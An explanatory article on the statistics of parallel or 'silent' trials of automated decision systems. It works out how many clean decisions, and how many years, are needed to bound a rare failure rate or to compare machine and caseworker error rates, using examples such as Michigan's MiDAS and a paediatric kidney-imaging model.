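# How long a parallel test must run to detect rare failures in automated decision systems

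## What a parallel test is and what decides its length

A parallel test is a trial in which a machine and people decide the same cases, but only the people's decisions take effect. Organisations run such trials before handing decisions, such as approving benefit claims or reading X-rays, to an automated system. Software engineers call this shadow mode or a parallel run. In medicine it is usually called a silent trial, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

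Nobody suffers from the machine's mistakes during the test, because nobody acts on them. But the test contains only the cases that arrive while it runs. A mistake the machine makes in one case out of ten will turn up on the first morning, while one it makes in one case out of 100,000 may not turn up for months. A clean record may then mean that the machine is safe or merely that the test was short. How long the test must run depends on how rare a failure the organisation cares about and on what it wants to find out.

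### One case, step by step

For example, a benefits agency might decide 2,000 applications each working day, or 500,000 a year. It wants a machine to take over these decisions and first runs a six-month parallel test, which covers 250,000 applications.

In a parallel test, an automated system and a caseworker decide the same application separately. The system's decision is stored, and the caseworker, who doesn't see it, makes the decision the applicant receives. Overnight, a program compares the two. If they agree, the pair will probably be archived unread. If they differ, a reviewer judges which was right, preferably without knowing which came from the system. In a trial of 2,000 applications a day for 125 days, a 5% disagreement rate would give reviewers 100 files a day and 12,500 in total, so review can account for a large part of the test's cost.

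Hiding the machine's answer from the people making the real decisions keeps their decisions independent of it. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for a blockage. The clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in the British health service that also hid the system's output from radiologists. This was partly to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion.

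Judging whether the machine or the people were right is the step most often neglected in published trials. Without an independent check, a parallel test measures only how often the machine agrees with people, who can also be wrong. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical facts on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied considerably. No formal guidelines for such trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

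### How it differs from other tests

A test on stored cases is quicker. The agency runs last year's files through the machine and compares the answers with what it now knows about those cases. Officials can also write test cases to which they know the right answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025) recommends these "known outcome" scenarios to Australian agencies. Neither method tests the machine on the data that come in on an ordinary day, which can be drastically different.

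Kwong and colleagues scored their model by the probability that it ranks a blocked kidney above an unblocked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 on stored images. On the first 523 kidneys of the silent trial it scored 0.50, and at the chosen cut-off it flagged every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger and the affected side differed, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the image file format, since the stored images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. The score rose to about 0.85 after the team re-saved the live images as JPEGs. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

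In a staged release, the machine's decisions take effect, so the first rare failure affects a real person. The release starts with a small share of cases, a stage engineers call a canary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shadow mode as passive and an A/B test, which sends some users through the new system, as active.

A randomised trial also assigns treatments by chance, so that any difference in people's later outcomes can be traced to the treatment. A parallel test cannot show whether the treatment caused a difference. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports a parallel test in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In September 2022, the researchers' model identified the 100 tenants facing eviction whom it rated most likely to become homeless within a year, while the county continued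 to distribute assistance through its waiting list. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and 17 of those 22 had neither requested nor received rental assistance.

So the model found people the county had overlooked. The results don't show whether paying their rent would have kept them housed, because the county did not pay it. Twelve people on the list did get assistance through the ordinary process, and if that helped some of them, the 22 understates how good the predictions were. The team planned a randomised trial to settle both points, though it recognised the ethical problem of withholding money from eligible people who would otherwise have got it.

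*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) puts the tests in a sensible order: stored cases, then shadow mode, then live use on low-risk tasks with a person to fall back on, and a randomised comparison where the organisation can run one. It also recommends fixing the acceptance criteria before testing starts. This matters for the length of a trial because an agency that sets its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the trial satisfies.

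### The terms

A failure is a decision wrong enough to cause the harm the test is meant to guard against. The agency defines that harm before the test starts. A misspelt name in a letter is an error, but it would not normally count as a failure. In the benefits agency example, a grave failure means a wrong refusal that leaves a household with no income.

The failure rate, written *p*, is the probability that one decision is a failure. Suppose the machine's rate of grave failures is one in 100,000 decisions. At full volume, it would cause five grave failures a year. The agency does not know this rate, and the trial should help the agency find it.

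Exposure, written *n*, is the amount of experience in the test. Here the unit is decisions, while a test of driverless cars would count miles or hours. The six-month trial has an exposure of 250,000 and would contain *n* × *p* = 2.5 grave failures on average, though any particular trial may contain none, or six. Exposure is smaller for any one group of applicants. If one application in 500 comes from a foster carer, the trial has an exposure of 500 for faults that affect only foster carers.

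The agency can use a trial to compute an upper bound on *p*, but not *p* itself. The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, by convention 95%. 95% confidence means that if many agencies ran such trials and computed their bounds in the same way, at least 95 in 100 of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. After *n* independent decisions without a failure, the 95% bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

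Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. When a test with low power finds no difference between the machine and the caseworkers, the agency learns very little.

### Three aims, three lengths

Six months can be ample for one purpose and hopeless for another.

The agency may only want to see the failure at least once, so that its engineers can study it. The chance that *n* decisions contain no failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 66% for one month of the trial, or about 42,000 decisions, and 8% for the full six months. The full trial therefore has a 92% chance of producing at least one grave failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 decisions, or a little over seven months. These figures assume that somebody recognises the failure when it happens.

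Ruling out a failure rate above some limit is harder. If the limit is one in 100,000, the six-month trial is slightly too short even with no grave failures, because the upper bound is then 1.2 in 100,000. A longer trial would lower the bound, but only with few or no grave failures, and a machine whose true rate is right at the limit will probably have too many. A machine can pass with any reliability only if its true rate is well below the limit.

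The agency may also want to show that the machine is no worse than its caseworkers. This means comparing two unknown rates, and chance affects both counts. Suppose the trial finds six grave failures, each in a different case, four by the machine and two by caseworkers. If both were equally prone to fail, six failures would split at least that unevenly 69% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the machine is worse. For failures this rare, the comparison needs far more cases than six months can supply.

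### What a short test does catch

Short tests are still useful, because some automated systems fail so often that a morning's work would expose them. The best-documented case is probably the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which the state's unemployment agency used to find and penalise benefit fraud. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and handled cases going back to 2007.

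The state later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 cases that the computer had started and an investigator had then taken up. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher figure of 93% that January, from an earlier review that had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases.

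Suppose someone had drawn 30 of the computer's fraud findings at random in the first week and checked them properly. With 85% of findings wrong, 25 or 26 of the 30 would have been wrong on average, and the chance of finding 15 or fewer wrong is below one in 100,000. The 40,195 findings average more than 80 per working day, so the sample would have been less than half a day's output.

A reversal doesn't prove innocence. The agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. That supports the overpayment findings but does less to defend the fraud findings, because fraud requires intent. A small sample would have been enough even if the error rate were well below 85%. If one finding in five had been wrong, a sample of 30 checked cases would have had only about a 1 in 800 chance of containing no wrong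 findings.

For this check to work, the 30 cases had to be fraud findings, and the checker had to compare them with weekly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim statement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to the agency's averaging of a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefit in March could appear to have been earning in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A caseworker who applied the same averaging rule would have agreed with the computer, and a parallel test that looked only at disagreements would have counted the case as a success.

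Waiting for complaints was a poor substitute for a parallel test because the warning they gave was late and ambiguous. According to FOX 17 (2016), a state audit showed that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, a year and a half after the automatic findings began. The backlog had also started to grow before MiDAS went live.

The grave failure in the benefits example is 85,000 times rarer than a wrong finding by Michigan's computer. A check of thirty cases would have a 0.03% chance of including a grave failure.

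### Two clocks

One limit on what a trial can show is the number of decisions it covers. An agency that needs results sooner can pool its decisions with those of other agencies. If ten agencies of the same size ran the same system and pooled their results, they would pass 250,000 decisions in two and a half weeks.

The other factor that decides a test's length is the calendar. Vajiac and colleagues needed twelve months to test a list of only 100 people, because they were waiting to see who became homeless within a year. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome in silent trials, one that correlates with the outcome that matters. This shortens the wait but makes the result depend on the correlation. Some situations also occur at times that have nothing to do with how many applications a trial handles. A trial from January to June doesn't include December, and it will most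 likely miss a recession with a return period (the average time between one and the next) of ten years. Pooling ten agencies for two and a half weeks would not help with either, since all ten would cover the same two and a half weeks.

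## How long a test without failures must run

Even a dangerous machine can have a clean trial, meaning one with no failures, by chance. If each decision independently has probability *p* of being a failure, the chance of a clean trial of *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The agency needs *n* to be large enough that a dangerous machine is unlikely to have a clean trial.

At 95% confidence, improbable means a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

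*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The numerator is −2.996. When *p* is small, the denominator is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. To rule out a grave failure rate of one in 100,000, the agency needs 299,572 clean decisions, or about 300,000.

The same number of decisions gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the machine's failure rate is exactly at the limit, since such a machine has a 5% chance of finishing the test without one. The chance of seeing a failure is smaller for a machine that fails less often. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of seeing a failure in 300,000 decisions is only 26%.

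### The rule of three

After a trial without failures, the agency knows *n* and wants an upper bound on *p*. Solving the same equation for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which the rule of three approximates as 3/*n*. Many doctors know the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from an earlier paper. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, and it causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3 divided by the number of patients, which is 3/167, or 1.8%. That is twelve times the risk of the old agent, so the report can't rule out that the new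 one is ten times as dangerous. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

The approximation 3/*n* is slightly too high, but this matters only in small samples. According to Browne's reply to Winkler and colleagues (in Browne and Eddings, 2002), it is 7.8% too high after 20 trials and about 2% too high after 80. After 250,000 trials, it is about 0.1% too high. Browne's reply also gives the exact formula with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, an error that would make the agency's bound 58 times too low.

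### From decisions to months

Dividing *n* by the daily volume gives the length of the trial. The table assumes 2,000 decisions each working day and no failures.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate | Clean decisions for 95% confidence | Time for 95% | Time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1.5 working days | 2.3 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 30,000 | 15 working days | 23 working days |
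| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 300,000 | 7.2 months | 11 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 every 2 years | 3 million | 6 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 20 years | 30 million | 60 years | 92 years |

A test must run ten times as long to show that failures are below a limit ten times stricter. The agency could finish a test for a limit of one in 1,000 on the second day. A limit of one in a million would take six years to test, and the agency would probably replace the machine before then.

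The planned six-month trial falls between two rows of the table. If it records no grave failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2 in 100,000, so the agency still could not rule out a machine that would wrongly leave an average of six households a year without an income. Such a machine would cause more than six grave failures in about four years out of ten.

Raising the confidence level lengthens the test less than setting a stricter limit does. Going from 95% to 99% confidence replaces the 3 in 3/*p* with 4.6, which makes the test about 50% longer. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, applies this to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To show with 99% confidence that the software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. For a limit of once in 10,000, they need 46,000.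 Engineers ran this kind of test on the protection system of the Sizewell B power station in England after the station had received its licence, which was practical because they could simulate the emergencies.

At licensing, the evidence had been weaker. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts agreed that they could support only one in 1,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. So it can be worth checking whether the limit is stricter than necessary before committing to a test ten times as long.

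The length of a test can also be measured in hours or miles instead of decisions. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples of 3 and 4.6 for hours of operation, and researchers at RAND applied the same reasoning to the miles a driverless car must cover. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

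### When the machine fails during the test

One failure doesn't make a trial useless, but it raises the bound. The agency now looks for the failure rate at which one failure or fewer would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 0.05

The bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and about 6.3/*n* after two. For the six-month trial, the bound is 1.9 in 100,000 after one grave failure and 2.5 in 100,000 after two, or between nine and thirteen grave failures a year.

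A rule that allows no failures also rejects many machines that are safe enough. Suppose the agency demands 300,000 decisions without a grave failure, and the machine's true failure rate is half the permitted one. It should pass, but it will cause 1.5 grave failures on average during the trial and has only a 22% chance of causing none. A machine with a tenth of the permitted failure rate passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a machine would need a failure rate 58 times lower than the limit.

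The agency can make the test fairer by allowing some failures and running it longer. Passing any test in the next table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

| Failures allowed | Decisions | Time | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 7.2 months | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 11.4 months | 31% | 92% |
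| 2 | 630,000 | 15.1 months | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 1.7 million | 3.4 years | 77% | over 99% |

Allowing one failure is worth the longer test if the machine's failure rate is far below the limit, but if the rate is only somewhat below it, no test of reasonable length is likely to show that.

The agency has to choose the row before the trial starts. If it planned for no failures, saw one in month five, and then extended the trial to 474,000 decisions, the length for a trial that allows one failure, a machine right at the limit would have two ways to pass. Its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions after further failures would raise it more.

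After a grave failure, the engineers will want to fix the fault, and the agency will want to keep the months of testing it already has. Littlewood advises against counting those months for safety-critical software, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault may be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last repair. A fix five months into a 7.2-month test would then extend the whole test to more than a year. An update from the supplier would restart the count for the same reason, even if nothing had gone wrong.

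This may throw away good evidence, since removing 20 faults from a program usually makes it better. Engineers use statistical models, called reliability growth models, to project the improvement forward. But the improvement slows down. Frequent faults cause failures early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing each of them helps less. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of all faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding one of these takes luck, and fixing it makes almost no difference to the failure rate.

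### How probable it is that the machine is safe

The derivation above starts from an assumed failure rate and gives the probability of a clean trial. Calculating the probability of a failure rate from a clean trial requires Bayes' rule and a prior, which states how probable each failure rate was before the trial. So 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that the machine is below the limit, although Ladkin and Littlewood describe it in nearly those words, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement.

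The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable. After *n* decisions without a failure, the rate then has a 95% probability of being below a limit of about 3/(*n* + 1). This is the rule of three again, so the common reading of that rule is right for anyone who starts from this prior. But the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use when they want to assume as little as possible, puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, and its 95% limit is only about 1.9/*n*. For the six-month trial, the 95% limit is six grave failures a year with the uniform prior and 3.8 with the Jeffreys prior. The expected number is two a year with the uniform prior and one with the Jeffreys prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that of the common priors meant to be neutral, only the uniform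 prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues object to using any such prior when there are no failures. Both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior give half their probability to failure rates above 50%, which nobody believes of a drug that has reached patients. They prefer a prior that reflects what people actually believe. For the contrast agent, they start from an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a failure, their estimate falls to 0.022% and their 95% upper bound to 0.11%, compared with an upper bound of 1.8% from the rule of three.

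The estimate drops sevenfold on very little evidence. The old agent would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the clean record hardly distinguishes the new agent from the old. The drop comes from the shape of the curve fitted to the two assumptions, which puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in 100 million. Few radiologists would agree with that if asked directly. An honest prior is a good idea, but the agency would need to check how much probability its prior gives to very low rates, because that determines the estimate after a clean trial.

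Their other argument, that a cautious bound can lead to a risky decision, is stronger. Their example is the newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three authors. She was the first baby to test positive in a programme that had already screened about 13,000 others for certain rare metabolic disorders, all of them correctly negative. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. The chance that she had it depended on how often the test gives a false alarm, and it had not yet given one. The rule of three puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper limit as the rate gives about a 2% chance that she was ill, while their own estimate of one false alarm in 14,000 gives about 5%. The cautious figure therefore makes a real alarm easier to dismiss.

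An agency could choose wrongly between its caseworkers and a machine if it judged the machine by the upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose the caseworkers are known to cause four grave failures a year, and the machine had none in a six-month trial. The upper bound for the machine is six failures a year, so the agency would keep the caseworkers, even though the machine's average under a uniform prior is only two a year. The average is better for choosing the option with less expected harm, although the bound is the right number for promising that a limit holds.

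Eddings, in the other letter, suggested reporting how well each failure rate fits the data, without using priors. For example, a trial without failures is one-twentieth as probable if the failure rate is at the 95% bound as it is if the rate is zero. Winkler replied that this doesn't give people the probability they need, because somebody usually has to make a decision.

For such decisions, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest using 2/(5*n*) as the single best estimate after *n* clean trials. For the agency this gives 0.8 grave failures a year. The formula is convenient but can make almost any change look like an improvement. In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then introduced an X-ray check and had none in the next 125. The formula gives 0.32%, which they read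 as a reduction in risk. But at the old rate, 125 insertions would be free of complications 61% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in a 1993 paper that a system that has run for some time without a failure has about an even chance of running for the same time again without one. With the uniform prior, the probability that the next *m* decisions are clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about one half when *m* equals *n*. After half a year without a grave failure, the agency therefore has about an even chance of another such half-year and a 9% chance of five more clean years. The Jeffreys prior gives 71% for the next half-year, which is still weak assurance.

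After half a year without failures, the chance of more than three failures in the next half-year is about 6%, assuming a uniform prior. Tuyl and colleagues found that the rule of three had been misread in the literature as meaning there would be at most three.

### Flight software, and an exception for slow systems

Testing the software that flies an aircraft would take far longer than the agency's figures, too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in 10 billion hours on average. Testers would wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure on a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side. Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten units.

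Even this figure understates the test time needed, because it is only the average time until one failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, the 10,000 units would have to run without a failure for three times as long, or about 340 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether repairing faults as testing revealed them would help. They took a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth, and assumed the trend would continue. To reach the aviation requirement, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear.

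They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The requirement is set per hour of flight, but each input is a chance for the software to fail. A flight control system that takes in ten inputs a second has 360,000 such chances in ten hours, so it must be extraordinarily reliable on each input. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances to fail, and testers can feed it stored inputs much faster than they would arrive in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 32 years for a system with one input an hour, 16 months for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month.

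A machine that decides benefit applications is one of the slow systems. But if it needed a tenth of a second per application, it could process 300,000 stored applications in a little over eight hours and 3 million in three and a half days. The agency could then finish the six-year test from the first table within a week.

But it would have only the machine's answers. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check each answer, and that this often takes longer than producing it. A computer can check sums or chess moves. To identify a wrong refusal, somebody has to know the right decision, and in a parallel test that knowledge comes from caseworkers, who decide 2,000 applications a day. The agency could use old files that caseworkers have already decided, but it would have to trust those decisions, and old files can differ from live ones in unexpected ways, as the kidney scans did.

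### What the arithmetic assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because engineers were putting large numbers into these formulas without checking whether the formulas applied. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Those hours are not separate trials, because an operating system carries information in its memory from one hour to the next. At best, each run from switching on to shutting down counts as one trial. A hundred million trials would be plenty for the limit in question, but the logs cover far fewer runs than that.

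The agency's calculation likewise assumes that each decision is independent. If one corrupted wage file can cause forty wrong refusals, 300,000 decisions contain fewer than 300,000 separate chances to fail, and the bound is too low.

The failure rate also has to stay constant during the trial and afterwards, so neither the system nor the mix of cases can change. A system that keeps learning from the cases it decides breaks this condition, and it is not clear whether a bound calculated in January applies to the version running in June. Ladkin and Littlewood require the mix of inputs in later use to be identical to the mix in the test, not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurs in the test but occasionally occurs in service, the software will occasionally fail, even if it never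 failed in the test. For the agency, a new type of benefit or a redesigned application form could have the same effect.

Sometimes nobody knows which conditions need to stay the same. In another of their examples, the developer of a fairly critical piece of software assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A test with the signal present would not have revealed that fault, however many hours it ran without a failure.

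Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half of the grave failures, 300,000 decisions with no detected failure provide only as much evidence as 150,000 would with perfect detection, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to two in 100,000.

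## How long it takes to compare machine and human error rates

A machine may pass the test for a limit of one in 100,000 and still be worse than the people it replaces. Caseworkers' grave mistakes are also rare, so a trial gives only a rough estimate of either rate. If caseworkers cause one grave failure in 100,000 applications and the machine causes two, handing over the decisions would increase grave failures from five a year to ten.

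If the agency already knew the caseworkers' error rate exactly, it would need about 800,000 applications for a good chance of noticing that the machine's rate was twice as high. If it has to measure both rates in the trial, it may need 1.86 million. Both figures are larger than the 300,000 clean decisions needed for the bound in the previous section.

### Which cases count

Suppose the trial ran for two years and covered a million applications, with these results:

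| | People decide correctly | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides correctly | 999,974 | 6 |
| Machine fails | 16 | 4 |

The machine failed 20 times and people failed 10 times. The four applications on which both failed don't affect the difference of ten, which comes from the 16 on which only the machine failed and the 6 on which only people failed. These 22 are the discordant cases. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions about videos, treats the number of discordant cases as the effective sample size. In that audit, a gain of 3.0 percentage points was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the smaller gain disagreed less often.

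If the machine and the caseworkers were equally prone to fail, each discordant case would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how surprising the split would then be. With *b* failures by the machine alone and *c* by people alone, it computes

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

For counts of 16 and 6, the test statistic is 2.13. Fair coin tosses would give a value at least that far from zero about 3.3% of the time. That figure comes from a normal approximation, which is unreliable for small counts. The exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 5.2%.

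*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reanalyses a real study that has the same discordant counts. Of its 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, 16 had a complete response only after an extra round of treatment, and 6 had one only before it. The two forms of the test give 3.3% and 5.3% here as well, although the agency's trial has 6,200 times as many cases. The concordant cases affect only the size of the difference, which is ten in 161 for the patients and ten in a million for the agency.

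The exact test is conservative. Fagerland and colleagues found that when there was no real difference, it raised a false alarm barely more than 3% of the time, even with 100 pairs and a nominal rate of 5%. They prefer a variant called mid-*p*, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and kept the false alarm rate within 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they tried. The choice matters most when there are very few discordant cases. If there are four and the machine is at fault in all of them, a one-sided mid-*p* test is significant at the 5% level, while the exact test would require a fifth such case. However, if the machine and the human were equally likely to be at fault in each case, the machine would be at fault in all four 6.3% of the time.

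Comparing two error rates is also easier to review than putting a bound on one. When the only options are to grant or refuse, the machine and the human disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Reviewers can therefore skip the agreements, because cases where both are wrong add equally to both error rates and don't change the difference.

### From discordant cases to years

The length of the test depends on the discordant rate, written ψ, and on the difference between the two failure rates, written δ. After *n* cases, the machine will on average have *n*δ more failures than people. Chance makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of about √(*n*ψ). To be significant, the excess must exceed *z*<sub>α</sub> standard deviations, and to get there with the desired power, its average must lie another *z*<sub>β</sub> standard deviations higher. Setting *n*δ equal to (*z*<sub>α</sub>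 + *z*<sub>β</sub>)√(*n*ψ) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × ψ / δ²

The agency wants to know only whether the machine is worse, so it can use a one-sided test. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, and for 80% power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842. The square of their sum is 6.18. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol for a dental trial, uses a longer formula that subtracts δ² from ψ in one place, but the subtraction makes almost no difference for failures as rare as the agency's.

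If the machine fails twice in 100,000 cases and people fail once, and they never fail on the same application, the discordant rate is three in 100,000 and the difference is one in 100,000. The formula gives 1.86 million cases, or 3.7 years. By then the machine should have failed about 37 times and people about 19 times. A two-sided test would take 4.7 years. If the machine failed only one and a half times as often as people, even the one-sided test would take more than 12 years, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the difference.

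The planned six-month trial would contain, on average, five failures by the machine and two or three by people, and the exact test would have only about a 12% chance of showing that the machine was worse. This figure is the average of the test's power at every possible number of discordant cases, weighted by the probability of each number, which is the method SAS statistical software uses for exact calculations.

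The test is shorter when the machine and the caseworkers fail on some of the same applications. This may happen with applications that are hard for everyone, such as those with missing wage records.

| Human failures that are also machine failures | Discordant cases per 100,000 | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.86 million | 3.7 years |
| Half | 2 | 1.24 million | 2.5 years |
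| All | 1 | 620,000 | 15 months |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range for the discordant rate. The rate is lowest when one side fails only on applications where the other also fails, and highest when the two fail independently. For failures this rare, independence means practically no overlap, since both would fail on the same application about once in 10,000 years. An agency that knows nothing about the overlap should therefore plan for 3.7 years. Using separate applications for the machine and the caseworkers would be worse, because each side would need 1.86 million.

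The 15 months in the last row is a slight underestimate. That test would produce only about six discordant cases, all of them failures by the machine, and the normal approximation is inaccurate for so few. The one-sided exact test needs at least five, and the chance of getting five or more is 74%, not 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 670,000 cases, or 16 months. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* that five discordant cases would not be enough for a two-sided exact test, however they split.

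When nobody knows the discordant rate in advance, a statistician can count the discordant pairs partway through the trial, without learning which side each one favours, and then reset the remaining length. The false-alarm rate stays within its limit because the count doesn't reveal which side is ahead. Stopping early because one side is ahead needs stricter rules. Schepers and colleagues developed the method for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma. In their simulations, power stayed at about 84% whether 17.5% or 30% of pairs were discordant, because the second stage of the trial averaged 68 patients in one case and 23 in the other.

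The agency could do the same after a year. It should expect about 15 discordant cases with no overlap and five with full overlap, so the count would at least suggest which row of the table applies.

### Showing that the machine is no worse

If the machine's error rate were twice the caseworkers', the six-month trial would still show no significant difference 88% of the time. A non-inferiority test deals with this by changing the starting assumption to be that the machine is worse than people by at least a stated margin. The trial must then provide enough evidence to reject that assumption.

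*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with this design, in which each stroke patient gets two ward rounds on the same day, one by video and one in person, to test whether the video assessments are correct nearly as often. If the margin, meaning the shortfall allowed, is zero, the standard test for such data becomes McNemar's test. But that margin is of no use to an agency whose machine is exactly as good as its caseworkers, because the machine would pass only 5% of the time, however long the trial ran.

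Suppose the machine and people each fail once in 100,000 cases, never on the same case, and the agency wants to rule out that the machine's failure rate is higher by one in 100,000. The discordant rate is then two in 100,000, and the margin replaces δ in the formula. For an 80% chance of success, the test needs 1.24 million cases, which takes two and a half years. If the machine failed half as often as people, the test would take roughly ten months, because the true difference would be further below the margin.

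The machine could pass the test with an error rate almost twice that of the caseworkers. The margin in this example amounts to five more households a year without an income. The agency has to use its own judgment, rather than statistics, to decide whether it can accept that in exchange for benefits such as faster decisions.

Margins from other fields can be far too wide when failures are rare. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of five percentage points to compare Google's mammography system with human readers. That margin is reasonable when the first reader catches 44% of cancers, counting those that came to light up to 39 months later. For the agency, an increase of five percentage points would mean 25,000 more grave failures a year.

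A relative margin avoids this problem but can make the test impractically long. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) allowed the system to find up to 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists. If the agency allowed its machine 15% more grave failures than its caseworkers, the margin would be 0.15 in 100,000, and the test would need about 55 million cases, or 110 years.

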